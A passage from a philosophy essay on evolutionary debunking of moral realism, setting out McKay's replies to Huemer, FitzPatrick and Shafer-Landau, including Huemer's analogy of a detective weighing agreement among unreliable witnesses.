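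Countries also did not reach these values independently, since they trade with, copy and sometimes conquer each other. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, adds that some liberal ideas, such as that people should judge each other by virtue and competence rather than race or class, probably survive and spread because they bring economic advantages. He also points out that other liberal convictions, such as that women are entitled to education and sexual freedom, do not catch on easily in many parts of the world.

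Calling the change progress may also assume what Huemer wants to prove. People who judge the past by their present values will tend to see improvement whichever way those values changed. If societies had come to accept slavery, their members might have called that progress too.

Some moral change involves correcting mistakes that people can identify without appealing to liberal values. Anyone who defended slavery by saying that enslaved people did not mind losing their children was wrong about what those parents felt. Empathy may have helped others notice this mistake and judge suffering more accurately, even if it didn't reveal an objective duty to prevent it.

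### Reflection that starts from evolved feelings

The philosopher William FitzPatrick thinks realists can rely on reasoning even if many intuitions are unreliable. In his example, people condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls because it is cruel and unjust and deprives them of central human goods. He argues that the treatment is wrong for these reasons, and that people believe it is wrong because they have understood them. He thinks evolution supplied the raw materials for thinking, but people can now follow standards of inquiry that selection did not set, as they do in mathematics and philosophy.

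McKay replies that people can't reason about whether an act is wrong without some idea of what makes acts wrong. If they got that idea from earlier moral reasoning, that reasoning must have started from something too. Traced back far enough, their reasoning starts from an idea they did not reason their way to, and McKay thinks evolution shaped it.

McKay compares moral reflection to the work of a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. One assistant tells him not to worry, because he will reach the right conclusions if he thinks about the data carefully enough. The scientist might be able to correct the data with knowledge he acquired elsewhere, but thinking carefully about the data won't by itself make them accurate. McKay argues that ethics has no such independent source of knowledge, since all moral thinking depends on moral intuitions.

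A realist could look for starting points that natural selection didn't shape. Russ Shafer-Landau suggests the belief that all people have equal moral value, which doesn't seem to help anyone reproduce. McKay thinks this makes matters worse for the realist. Selection normally makes basic abilities accurate, as it did with eyesight, so he would expect an ability it didn't shape to be inaccurate. He thinks moral intuitions that selection did shape are also unlikely to be accurate, because it favoured them for their usefulness.

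McKay does not think culture solves the problem either. Ideas are also subject to selection, and those that spread may be the ones that lead people to have more children or to conquer their neighbours. For example, the belief that contraception is immoral may spread because people who hold it have larger families. If some ancestors instead chose moral rules by careful thought, they faced the same difficulty about where to start.

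Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offer another starting point. They think the concepts involved are enough to make it true that cruelty is wrong. McKay answers that understanding the word "mermaid" is enough to know that any mermaid has a tail, but not that there are mermaids. Likewise, if nothing counts as cruelty unless it is wrong, people can't tell just from the meaning of the word whether any act is cruel in that sense. If someone burned a cat and enjoyed causing it agony, whether this was wrong would still be a further question.

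McKay is persuasive about where moral reasoning starts, but he may underestimate how far it can take people from there. Someone who cares about her own pain, and can find no relevant difference between it and a stranger's, may conclude that the stranger's pain matters too, even without an evolved feeling of concern for strangers. Selection could have given her the ability to notice such similarities because it helps with ordinary problems, such as recognising that two snakes are equally dangerous. But her reasoning still starts from the belief that her own pain matters, and it depends on a judgment about which differences are relevant.

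### Agreement among unreliable witnesses

Huemer disputes the claim that reasoning can't produce reliable beliefs from unreliable intuitions. He imagines a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two of them report the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four each report a different one. At least four witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still be fairly confident of the number two of them gave.

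Witnesses who were guessing a licence number would be unlikely to agree, because there are so many numbers they could report. A licence number with six letters or digits has 36 possibilities for each place, or about 2.2 billion in all. Six witnesses make 15 pairs, so if they were all guessing, the chance that any two would match is about 15 in 2.2 billion, or 1 in 145 million. Huemer suggests that moral intuitions could work in the same way. Even if only a third were accurate, those would tend to fit together, while the mistaken ones would conflict with the accurate ones and with each other.

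McKay's scientist could use the same method if his assistants had made unrelated mistakes. If five thermometers are wrong in different ways, two good ones that give the same reading may still show the temperature. But if the factory set all the thermometers ten degrees too high, they will all give the same wrong reading.

Huemer's argument therefore works only if mistaken intuitions err in different ways. His rules for choosing intuitions rely on the opposite assumption, that biases push people in predictable directions. He can use both methods without contradiction, comparing intuitions to remove scattered errors and using biology, psychology and history to find shared biases. Neither method would remove a bias that nearly everyone shares and nobody has identified. If natural selection made almost everyone care too little about strangers, then their beliefs about family loyalty, patriotism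 and punishment could fit together because they all reflected that bias.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. Two witnesses who independently give the same licence number are very unlikely to have done so by chance. If the detective asks only whether the car was red, at least three of the six must give the same answer, even if they are all guessing. Many moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, are also yes-or-no questions. A detailed set of moral principles that people in isolated societies worked out separately would be much better evidence, provided that shared feelings or interests did not explain the match.

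Huemer also notes that the witnesses have to do better than chance for their agreement to count as evidence. The detective can assume they do because they saw the car. If selection produced moral intuitions regardless of moral truth, a realist can't make the same assumption about them.
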